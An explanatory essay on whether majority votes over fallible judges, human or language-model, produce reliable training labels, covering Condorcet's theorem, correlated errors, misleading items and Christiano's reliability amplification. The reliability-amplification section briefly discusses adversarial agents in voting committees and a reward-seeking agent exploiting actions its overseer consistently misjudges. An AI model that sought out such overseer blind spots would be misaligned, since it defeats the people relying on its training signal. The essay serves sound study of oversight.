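# When repeated better-than-chance judgments fail to produce correct training data

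## Why might a judge only slightly better than chance be thought good enough?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, partly on judgments of the models' work. A judge, who may be a person or a much cheaper language model, reads one answer and decides whether it is right or acceptable, or reads two and decides which is better. These verdicts become training data. Some are used as labels, which the model learns to predict or imitate, and others as rewards, numbers that make well-scored answers more likely in future and badly scored ones less likely.

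Judges make more mistakes as work gets harder to check. A reviewer can quickly see whether a program runs, but not whether a forty-page safety analysis is sound. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, use the name *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully check. Much of that field looks for better ways to judge. An older, less demanding answer is that a judge only has to be right more often than a coin flip, because repeating the judgment will make up for its errors.

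The argument has five steps. An *item* is a question, answer or pair of answers that the judge has to assess.

1. On an item, the judge's verdict is right with probability above one half.
2. The developer collects many verdicts and combines them, usually by majority vote.
3. The mistakes cancel, so the combined label is almost surely right.
4. A model trained on such labels improves.
5. The improved model helps with the judging in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

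People can rely on some of these steps without the others. A teacher who averages five gradings of one essay needs only the first three. Step 4 has a recent mathematical version. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training on noisy rewards and concludes that, so long as the checker beats chance in a sense the paper defines, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Step 5 is the ambitious one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises a plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research. Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is safe to use, Agent 1 supplies the evidence about Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. The plan might work if small errors cancel out at every stage.

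The word "many" in step 2 can mean three things. A developer can put the same item to the same judge repeatedly, put it to several different judges, or collect one verdict per item over many thousands of items and train a model on all of them, in the hope that it learns the pattern most of the labels share and ignores the strays. Each method cancels different mistakes. Asking the same judge again removes only the mistakes that the judge would not make twice. A panel removes mistakes that its members do not share, and training removes, at best, those that follow no pattern the model can learn. The optimism about all three methods rests on the same piece of mathematics, which is more than two centuries old.

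### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher of the French Enlightenment, published his jury theorem in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives, a group of n people chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises:

- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.
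- *Competence.* Every voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.

The probability that the majority is right therefore rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) splits the same set-up into five assumptions: voters are equally competent, each is more likely than chance to be right, they vote independently, each votes for exactly one option, and there are exactly two options. Karge also lists where the theorem appears in work on AI, from ensembles of classifiers that vote on medical images to the question of whether affected people or normative experts should decide what AI systems are aligned to.

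The proof that a large group's majority is almost surely right is short. Under the two premises, each vote behaves like the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability p. By the law of large numbers, the share of right votes approaches p as the number of votes grows. Since p is above one half, the probability that most votes are right approaches 1. If p were below one half, the majority of a large group would almost surely be wrong, by the same proof.

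A different argument is needed to show that every enlargement of the group helps. Two voters added to a group of odd size can change the result only if the original group split by a single vote and both new voters vote against the side in front. Either the wrong side led by one and two right votes correct the result, or the right side led by one and two wrong votes overturn it. If each voter is right with probability p, the first case is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second. At p = 0.6 that ratio is 1.5, so adding the two voters makes the majority more likely to be right. At p = 0.5 the two cases are equally likely, so extra voters make no difference.

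### What the guarantee costs in votes

Condorcet's conclusion describes what happens as the number of verdicts grows without limit, but developers pay for each verdict. If each verdict has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority of 3 verdicts is right with probability 0.648, and the majority of 11 with probability about 0.75. Even with 11 verdicts, about one label in four would be wrong, which falls short of "almost surely right".

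A standard inequality of Hoeffding's gives a guarantee for any number of votes. It limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. The majority goes wrong only when the share of right votes falls short of p by at least p − 1/2, and putting that distance into the inequality, as Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, does in a few lines, gives

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

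Getting the bound on the error below 1% takes about 920 votes at p = 0.55. The bound is conservative, and the normal approximation, which estimates the error instead of bounding it, gives about 540. At p = 0.51, which is what "slightly better than chance" should mean, the figures are about 23,000 and 13,500. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the judge's edge over chance, so a judge with half the edge needs four times as many. Reducing the error has a smaller effect, since going from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of votes the bound requires.

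Some of those votes are wasted if the developer fixes their number in advance, because the reliability of a result depends on the margin, not the total. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula: when one side leads by d votes, it is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). With p = 0.7 and 14 votes, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split, the same as after a 2–0 split. A developer can therefore stop asking once one answer leads by a fixed margin. At p = 0.55, a lead of 23 is enough for 99% confidence.

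*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this stopping rule successfully. It cuts a long task into small subtasks, samples a language model repeatedly on each, and moves on when one candidate action is ahead by k votes. The required k grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and the method stays practical even as the model's error rate on a single step approaches one in ten. A rough calculation shows why. If each step has one right and one wrong candidate, and votes are independent and right with probability p = 0.9, a lead of 8 votes makes the chance of a wrong step about 2 in 100 million. The chance of getting all million steps right is then about 98%.

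Anyone who doubts the whole argument has to explain that result. Voting works there because competence on each step is far above one half and a mistake in one sample usually doesn't recur in the next. The paper explicitly relies on independent samples from a random process. Applying the result to a judge of essays, proofs or safety analyses requires evidence of both features.

### Better than which chance?

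One half is chance for a coin flip, but it can be far from the right baseline for a judge who accepts or rejects answers.

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers to some set of hard problems are wrong. A judge that rejects every answer without reading it has an *average accuracy* (the share of right verdicts over all items) of 90%. This is much better than a coin flip, but the verdicts give no information about any answer. A better measure is *Youden's J*, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect judge has J = 1, while the judge that rejects everything has J = 0 − 0 = 0. A judge that accepts everything also has J = 1 − 1 = 0, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that it gives any model a score of 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy.

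A judge can even have high accuracy and still be worse than chance. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones, again with 90% of answers wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.88, or about 80%, but its J is −0.02. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 10 correct ones and 108 wrong ones, so only 8.5% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 10% of the original set. A developer would get better training data by picking answers at random, but she couldn't tell this from the judge's 80% accuracy.

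Aksu's *odds law* generalizes the example. Filtering answers through a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 10/12. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when J is above zero. So for filtering training data, "better than chance" has to mean J > 0, which is also how Rad and colleagues use the term for rewards. In principle, a judge with a negative J is useful too, because one could reverse its verdicts, but finding out that J is negative requires some items with known answers.

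*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) also arrives at J, but starts from the problem of comparing how often models misbehave when a fallible judge does the counting. On average, the difference the judge measures between two models' rates of misbehavior is the true difference times J. In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but the lower J, 0.49 against 0.61. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick Judge B, which shrinks the measured differences between models more.

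Some real judges are this lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have a J of 0.21 and be about 91% accurate, which is less than the 92.5% it would score by accepting everything. Filtering with it would raise the share of valid feedback from 92.5% to about 94%.

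A majority vote among the 14 did not improve on this, rejecting only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. That is unsurprising, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when judges are usually wrong: the typical judge accepts an invalid item three times out of four, so adding votes makes its acceptance more likely. With an unlimited supply of independent judges with these rates, the majority would accept every item, valid or not, and its J would fall to zero. Yet valid feedback would get about 96% approval and invalid feedback about 75%, so any threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. Majority rule sets the threshold at 50%. A positive J therefore means that the verdicts contain information, but a majority vote can extract it only if the judge is right more than half the time on both correct and wrong answers.

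When the judge picks the better of two answers, most of this trouble disappears. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, J equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy above one half shows that the judge does better than chance. Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for such comparisons for that reason. With more than two possible answers, one half is too strict a threshold. In a vote among five options, the correct one can win with 30% support, because it only has to lead each of its rivals. Aksu proves a bound of the same exponential form for that case, with the lead in place of p − 1/2.

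Researchers who compare judges with human raters also often correct for chance with Cohen's κ (kappa), the share of agreement beyond what two raters would reach by luck given how often each uses each label. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language-model judges. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert preferences, the judge with the best κ agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a κ of 0.511. The gap between agreement and κ averaged 38.6 points across the 21 judges. Luck explains only part of this gap. If "A", "B" and "tie" are about equally common, as Norman and colleagues say they are, two raters would agree by luck about a third of the time, and 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. Much of the rest probably arises because the agreement score leaves out items that people called ties, while κ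 presumably keeps them. Even so, the same judge on the same benchmark can be described as having "85% agreement" or "a κ of 0.5", and people would trust it more if they saw the first figure.

All these measures average over many items, whereas Condorcet's p is the judge's *competence on an item*, the probability that its verdict on that item is correct. A judge can be right on average but usually wrong on a sizeable minority of items.

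### Mistakes that go away and mistakes that come back

Step 3 of the argument assumes that mistakes are random. Some are, as when the judge misreads a line, or when the random sampling by which a language model produces its text happens to lead to a wrong verdict that another try would have got right. A *random error* is a mistake that may or may not happen each time someone judges the item, independently of the other times. A *systematic error* recurs when the same judge, or another one, looks at the item again. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains the practical difference for an overseeing procedure that can put questions to a fallible human. The procedure can overcome random errors by sampling enough answers, but it has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error.

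Asking a language model the same question many times is one way to find out how much of its error is random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair, but the rate varied widely between pairs. The verdict never changed for about three pairs in ten. For eight of the 29 it flipped more than a fifth of the time, including one pair where it flipped 56% of the time, which is possible because the models could also declare a tie. Some of the flipping may come from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between trials.

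On average, 11 votes were enough to recover the model's 50-vote majority with 95% probability. Repeated voting recovers the verdict the model would give most often if asked indefinitely, but the experiment has no answer key to check whether that verdict is correct. When the model gives the same verdict every time, a second vote adds nothing, whether the verdict is right or wrong.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, and checked its votes against an answer key. One vote was right on 46.3% of the pairs, a majority of three on 47.5%, and a majority of five on 48.2%. If the votes had been independent and equally accurate on every pair, a majority of five would have lowered accuracy to about 43%, because a single vote was right less than half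 the time. Instead, accuracy hardly changed, because the model mostly gave the same answer each time. The *error correlation* (ρ) is 0 when mistakes fall on unrelated items and 1 when they fall on identical ones. Across the Qwen3 models on this benchmark, it was between 0.944 and 0.972. For models from another developer, MiniMax, it was between 0.664 and 0.706, which leaves voting more room to change accuracy, though not much.

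A defect can even make a judge's verdicts more repeatable. Norman and colleagues tested how often judges repeat their verdicts and how much they favour an answer because it comes first or second. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on repeatability but were strongly biased towards one position. A judge that always picks the first answer would have perfect repeatability, so anyone who took repeatability as a sign of quality would rank it top.

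Asking different judges is the obvious remedy, but it does not guarantee independence in Condorcet's sense, even if the judges never confer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise, because separate judges can still share causes such as the same evidence, concepts, methods and distractions. Two doctors may test a patient separately, but if something in the patient's physiology makes the test unreliable, it affects both results. Language models likewise share training data and often much of their training method. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that one panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

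If a million jurors all hear the same convincing liar, they will almost certainly convict the wrong man. For this reason, the encyclopedia entry rejects Condorcet's second conclusion, that very large groups are infallible, and treats theorems that reach it as arguments against their own premises. The entry considers a weaker conclusion defensible, that larger groups tend to do better, up to a limit set by the evidence they share.

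Bowkis and colleagues apply the same distinction to the chain of agents in step 5. They expect the errors in automated alignment research to be largely systematic, because the work includes many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and because copies of one model share weights, data and training. In most sciences an experiment eventually exposes a shared error, but they argue that in alignment research the error might not be exposed until a misaligned system is deployed.

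### Reliability amplification

The best-known attempt to turn the averaging argument into an alignment method is *reliability amplification*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in October 2016. He needed it because of a companion idea, capability amplification, which combines many calls to a weak, fast agent into a stronger, slower one. Combining calls makes failure more likely. If a task takes ten calls, each fails with probability 1%, and one failure ruins the whole, the result fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating the construction a few times makes failure nearly certain, however small the initial failure rate, so something has to bring the rate back down between rounds.

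Christiano models an agent's *policy*, the rule by which it picks its actions, as a random draw. The policy is benign on every input with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The question is whether copies of such an agent, acting together, can fail at a rate far below ε.

To make a single decision, his procedure draws three agents, lets them talk for a while, and has each propose an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

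If all three agents are benign, the outcome is fine. If two or more are adversarial, it may well be bad, but the probability of that is only about 3ε², which is negligible for small ε. The main risk is therefore that exactly one agent is adversarial, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random in that case would select the bad one a third of the time, for a total failure rate of about ε, which is no better than using a single agent. To improve on this, the benign agents have to recognise good actions, or each other, better than chance. Christiano hopes that any non-negligible advantage at this cuts the failure rate by some factor, and that repeating the procedure compounds the cuts.

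If the bad proposal wins with probability r when there is one bad agent, the new failure rate is about 3rε. In the best case, two benign agents always reach a correct consensus, so r is zero and the failure rate drops from ε to the order of ε², for example from 1% to about 0.03%. Christiano thinks it more likely that the agents recognise each other imperfectly, so each round only multiplies ε by a constant below 1.

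The number of calls needed depends heavily on that constant. With r = 0.3, slightly better than the one third that blind choice gives, each round removes a tenth of the failures, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. If each round calls three copies of the previous one, a single decision takes about 31 billion calls. Training a new agent to imitate the result of each round would avoid this growth, but the training adds errors of its own. The wider scheme for which Christiano designed the procedure relies on training of that sort.

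Christiano also notes that reinforcement learning has some reliability amplification built in, because the agent responds to expected reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time. The failures then change the expected reward of any action by at most 0.01, so an action that is much worse than the alternatives still has a much lower expected reward, and the agent should still avoid it. (He adds that this assumes the learning itself works almost perfectly.) This may be the most attractive form of the averaging argument, since it needs no separate vote. The reasoning is sound if the overseer has a 1% chance of failing on every action. But if the overseer always fails on one action in a hundred, the rewards for those actions can be off by the full 1, and an agent seeking high reward has a strong incentive to find them.

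He acknowledges several limits. Ordinary fault-tolerant computing runs a calculation three times and takes the majority, which works because all the sound runs produce the same answer, but open-ended decisions have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents with good answers cannot agree among themselves, no vote can reduce the error below 1%. In a sequence of decisions, choosing one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands, and if that agent later fails, the others cannot take over. The agents must also be roughly equal in ability, since a malicious superintelligence in a committee with two well-meaning humans would probably get its way. Arguing about proposals also takes time that the agents could spend thinking up better ones.

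One reader of the proposal asked whether the method depends on independent results, since a committee of three identical agents would be no use. Another pointed out that the scheme makes failure even more likely on questions where the agent is already very likely to fail. Christiano replied to the first objection that "benign" in his definition means benign on every input, so the chance of failure depends on which agent is drawn and not on the question it is given. The proposal therefore doesn't cover agents that are sound on most inputs but reliably wrong on a few. He had set those aside as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

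## What if the judge is right on average but usually wrong on some items?

Condorcet's theorem, like Christiano's proposal, does not cover judges that are reliably wrong on some items, because it assumes every verdict is equally likely to be right. Real judges find some items easier than others, and on some items the evidence is misleading, such as when a fluent proof has a hidden gap.

Suppose that a judge votes many times on each item, that the votes on any one item are independent, and that each is right with a probability q that depends on the item. Condorcet's reasoning then applies to every item separately. Enough votes make the majority almost surely right on items where q is above one half, and almost surely wrong on *misleading items*, where q is below one half. At exactly one half, the majority remains a coin flip. Over the whole set of items, the accuracy of the majority approaches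 a value called the *limiting accuracy*:

limiting accuracy = (share of items with q > 1/2) + ½ × (share of items with q = 1/2).

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove this for groups of human voters, and Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives it for repeated calls to a language model. In this formula, the distance of q from one half makes no difference. An item with a competence of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99, and an item at 0.49 counts as little as one that the judge always gets wrong. Average accuracy does depend on those distances, so it can differ greatly from the formula's result.

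### How far the limit can be from the average

Let the average accuracy a be above one half. At best, every item has competence a and the limit is 1. In the worst case, as few items are above one half as the average allows. For a given share m of items above one half, the average is highest when the judge is always right on those items and has competence just under one half on the rest. So a must be less than m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2, which means m must be greater than 2a − 1. The limit can therefore be anywhere from just above 2a − 1 to 1.

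A single vote is wrong with probability 1 − a, and unlimited voting can reduce that error rate to zero or almost double it. For a judge with 95% accuracy, the worst case is about 10% wrong labels, which a developer might tolerate. For a judge with 55% accuracy, it is about 90%. The guarantee is weakest for judges only slightly better than chance, whose errors voting was supposed to correct.

Three imaginary judges show what can happen in between.

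| | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X: 60% of items at 0.8, 40% at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge Y: 40% of items at 0.95, 60% at 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Judge Z: 60% of items at 0.8, 40% at 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Unlimited voting leaves Judge X's overall accuracy unchanged. It corrects the 20% of verdicts that were wrong on the easy items, which adds 12 percentage points, but it also overturns the 30% of verdicts that were right on the misleading items, which subtracts 12. For Judge Y, it adds 2 points and subtracts 27. A developer who knew only that Judge Y was right 65% of the time, and trusted Condorcet's theorem, would buy more votes, and with 101 votes per item, about half her labels would be wrong.

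### Why a small trial can mislead

Suppose the developer tests Judge Z on items with known answers. Its accuracy is 0.66 with one vote, 0.71 with three, 0.73 with five, and 0.74 with seven, nine or eleven. Accuracy seems to be levelling off near its maximum, so she might pay for 101 votes to be safe, which would lower it back to 0.66. Still more votes would push it towards 0.60.

The gains come early and the losses late. A proof in Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, shows why. Going from 2M − 1 votes to 2M + 1 changes the chance of a right majority on an item by an amount proportional to

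(2q − 1) × [q(1 − q)]^M.

The quantity in square brackets is 0.16 for an item the judge gets right with probability 0.8, and about 0.25 for an item at 0.45. The effect of each extra vote therefore shrinks much faster on the easy items. About ten votes are enough to make the majority reliably right on those, but it takes hundreds to make it reliably wrong on the misleading items, because each verdict there is close to a coin flip.

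For a judge with two kinds of item, Chen and colleagues also work out the number of votes that gives the highest accuracy. If a share α of the items has competence p₁, above one half, and the rest have competence p₂, below it, the best number is roughly

2 × ln[ (α/(1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂) ] ÷ ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

This comes to about 10 for Judge Z and 6 for Judge X. On simulated data, the formula gave the best number for every mix of items tested in the paper.

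Chen and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in a real model, GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They gave it four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school physics, common falsehoods, expert-level science and fact-checking, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On the 500 fact-checking claims, the majority answer's accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls per claim grew from 2 to 1,000. Splitting the questions by difficulty explained the curve, because accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and falling on the hard ones.

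The developer's trial of Judge Z contained a warning that the judge's competence varied between items. If it had been 0.66 on every item, eleven votes would have given an accuracy of about 0.87, well above the 0.74 she measured. Liu offers a similar test that needs only two votes per item, again on items with known answers. If pairs with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, three votes will do better than one, whatever the mix of items. Judge Z passes, since 39% of its pairs have exactly one right verdict and 14.5% have two wrong ones. But by Liu's bounds for unlimited voting, the same figures are compatible with accuracy approaching any limit between about 0.47 and 1. The test therefore justifies using three votes per item but doesn't show whether a hundred would help or hurt.

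### Why independence and competence are hard to have together

Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to Judge Z, even though the judge is right 66% of the time, because its votes are not independent across the whole set of items. The first vote on a randomly chosen item is wrong with probability 0.34. If that vote is wrong, the item is more likely to be one of the misleading ones, so the probability that the second vote is also wrong rises to 0.43.

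Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this conflict is general. Whether each premise holds depends on what we hold fixed when we define a voter's probability of being right.

Suppose we hold fixed everything that influences more than one juror in a single criminal trial, including the evidence, the deliberation and the temperature of the room. The votes are then plausibly independent, because only factors private to each juror still vary, such as how well she slept. But nobody can be sure that the jurors are competent on this trial, since an innocent defendant may have confessed to protect the real murderer.

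Suppose instead that the trial is drawn at random from all criminal trials. Jurors are probably right more often than wrong across those trials, so competence is plausible. But independence fails, because all the jurors judge the same trial. If 99 of 100 jurors turn out to have been wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, and the hundredth juror was probably wrong too.

Dietrich warns against a tempting argument that defends competence by considering a random trial but defends independence by considering a fixed one. People often make the same mistake when arguing for weak judges. The evidence that a judge beats chance is usually its average accuracy over a whole benchmark, but repeated samples from a model are independent only once the item is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that competence and independence are in tension in realistic decisions but don't logically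 contradict each other. Both could hold if no item were misleading.

Checking whether an item is misleading may be as hard as judging it because, as Dietrich observes, one must already know the right answer to know that the evidence favors the wrong one. Counting votes does not solve this problem. The political theorist Goodin points out that if 60% of a large electorate supports one proposition and 40% the other, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and one cannot tell which from the count.

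The vote margin can still be useful. With many votes, Judge Z's misleading items would split about 55 to 45 in favour of the wrong answer, and the easy ones 80 to 20 in favour of the right one. A developer who discarded every item with a close result would keep the easy 60% with almost perfect labels. She would lose all the hard items, which are probably the ones she most wanted labels for. If the judge's competence on the misleading items were 0.2, they would split 80 to 20 in favour of the wrong answer, and the margin would not distinguish them from the easy ones.

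### The competence-sensitive jury theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann try to resolve the tension by keeping the assumption that votes are independent once all shared causes are fixed, and weakening the assumption about competence. They first show that requiring only a good average competence is not enough. In their example, each economic adviser has a 0.99 chance of being right on half of all problems and a 0.49 chance on the other half. One adviser is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a huge panel is right only 50% of the time, just above the 48% minimum possible with that average. Accuracy falls slowly as the panel grows, and a panel of 1,001 advisers would still be right about 63% of the time.

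Their new premise, which the encyclopedia entry calls *tendency to competence*, requires a competence of 1/2 + ε to be at least as common as a competence of 1/2 − ε, for every distance ε. For example, items with a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as items at 0.3, and items at 0.55 at least as common as items at 0.45.

From these two premises they prove the *competence-sensitive jury theorem*:

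- The majority's accuracy rises, or at least never falls, as the group grows.
- It converges to the limiting accuracy, which is below 1 unless competence is above one half on every problem.

In the expression from Chen and colleagues, replacing q by 1 − q changes only the sign of (2q − 1). Two extra votes therefore help an item with q = 0.7 exactly as much as they hurt an item with q = 0.3. If every misleading item has at least one such counterpart, the total gains at least equal the total losses each time two votes are added.

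Adding votes can improve accuracy only modestly. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a voter's probability of being right is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on the remaining 5%. This distribution satisfies the premise. A single vote is right 57% of the time, and the majority of an unlimited number of votes is right 65% of the time. Voting reliably helps in this case, but more than a third of the labels would still be wrong.

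### Is tendency to competence reasonable for hard tasks?

The premise is plausible because a judge who cannot follow a technical argument at all should be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, and such items do not undermine the theorem. A judge should be wrong much more often than right only if something actively misleads them. Judges X, Y and Z all violate the premise, but partly because their items fall into two separate groups, a kind of distribution that Dietrich and Spiekermann consider artificial. If competence varied smoothly, a judge with many items at 0.45 would normally have many at 0.55 too.

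Dietrich adds that widespread incompetence would be unstable. People who noticed that they were wrong more often than right could reverse their judgments. A developer could do the same with a judge if she had some known answers and could recognise the kind of item on which the judge fails. For example, if a model always prefers the longer of two summaries and the shorter one is usually better, she can reverse its choices.

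But reversal does not help when the misleading items are scattered among sound ones that look like them, because reversing every verdict would make the verdicts on the sound items mostly wrong. Whether the premise holds also depends on which items one counts. Dietrich has in mind a natural class, such as all the cases that come before a court. In oversight, developers choose the class, and they have little reason to collect hundreds of votes on items that a quick check can settle. Suppose such a check removes the items on which the voter in Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustration has a competence of 0.8 or more. The premise then fails for the remaining items, since some are at 0.2 and none are at 0.8. A single vote on the remaining items is right only 44% of the time, and the accuracy of a majority vote approaches only 50% as votes are added.

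Items can also be designed to mislead, like the answer pairs in the LLMBar benchmark, and a model that learns to produce convincing answers may create more misleading items. So the premise that the judge beats chance on each item seems reasonable for a broad mix of ordinary tasks, but much less so for the hard tasks left over after easier checks, where developers would need it most. For those tasks, the premise needs evidence from similar items with known answers.

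The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one possible exception to the fallible limit. If every voter collects new, independent evidence, as when chemists run separate experiments on the same liquid, a larger group has more evidence. A judge who runs a new random test of a program for each vote comes close to this, unlike one who rereads the same essay a hundred times.

### More than two possible answers

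When a task has more than two possible answers, developers usually take the most common one, so the correct answer only has to get more votes than any other answer. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem to this method, known as plurality voting. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the probability that the correct answer wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

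How errors are spread over the wrong options can matter more than how many errors there are. List and Goodin calculate that if voters choose the right option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with 0.35 and 0.25, the right one gets the most votes 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 96.5% with 1,001. If there are five options, and voters choose the right one with probability 0.35 and the wrong ones with 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the right one gets the most votes 97% of the time with 101 voters. Each voter is less likely to be right in the second case, but the right option's lead over the most popular wrong one is 0.15 instead of 0.05.

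When errors concentrate on one wrong answer, a large vote can fail even if the judge beats chance. On one of the fact-checking items from Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. With four possible verdicts, 34% is better than blind guessing, but a large vote would almost surely be wrong. If the judge is right more than half the time on an item, a large vote will almost surely be right, because no wrong answer can be more common. Below one half, the result also depends on how the errors are spread across the wrong answers.

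Allowing a judge to abstain does not help in the limit of many votes. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) shows that the best accuracy of a very large ensemble depends only on how deceptive the questions are, meaning how often the answers that voters do give are wrong. Using more varied prompts may not help either. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that variety makes it likelier that at least one sample is correct, which helps if someone can recognise the correct one. A vote improves only if the correct answer becomes the most common, and varied prompts can also lower its rank.

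Better reasoning makes models more accurate, but it may also make their remaining errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The overall harm to voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also shrank by a factor of 2.7 the set of problems where variety among the answers could decide the vote.

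A model's confidence was a poor guide to which majorities to distrust. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none did reliably better than plain majority voting. A high probability assigned by a model to its answer could predict that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on.

### How often is the most common answer wrong?

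Several recent experiments sample models many times on questions with answer keys, which gives a rough idea of how common misleading items are. In most of them, the model answers questions rather than judging someone else's work, but the results are still relevant because developers can use a model's most common answer as a *pseudo-label*, a label that training treats as correct.

In *Best-of-∞*, the largest of these experiments, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open-weight models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. They found that majority voting generally improves with more samples. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of voting with unlimited samples was 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. The most common answer was therefore wrong on about 10% and 27% of the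 problems, respectively, and more sampling from the same model would not correct those errors.

Weaker models on harder questions can do worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

More capable models can repeat their remaining errors almost every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in substance, in all 15 further samples. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar pattern on the American law school admission test. Taking the majority of five answers instead of the first one corrected GPT-5 on only 18 of 1,037 questions and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. When GPT-5 missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 varied far more.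 Voting corrected 98 of its answers but made 58 right answers wrong, so the net gain of about four percentage points hid many new errors.

Some of these fixed errors depend on how the question is laid out. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people separately ran the same tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the distinct cases for every person who ran them, and on 50% for at least one. A minority of the questions appeared to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so not all of these cases were model errors. The models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of which answer was there. Shuffling the options between votes should make that part of the error random, but it wouldn't correct mistakes about the science.

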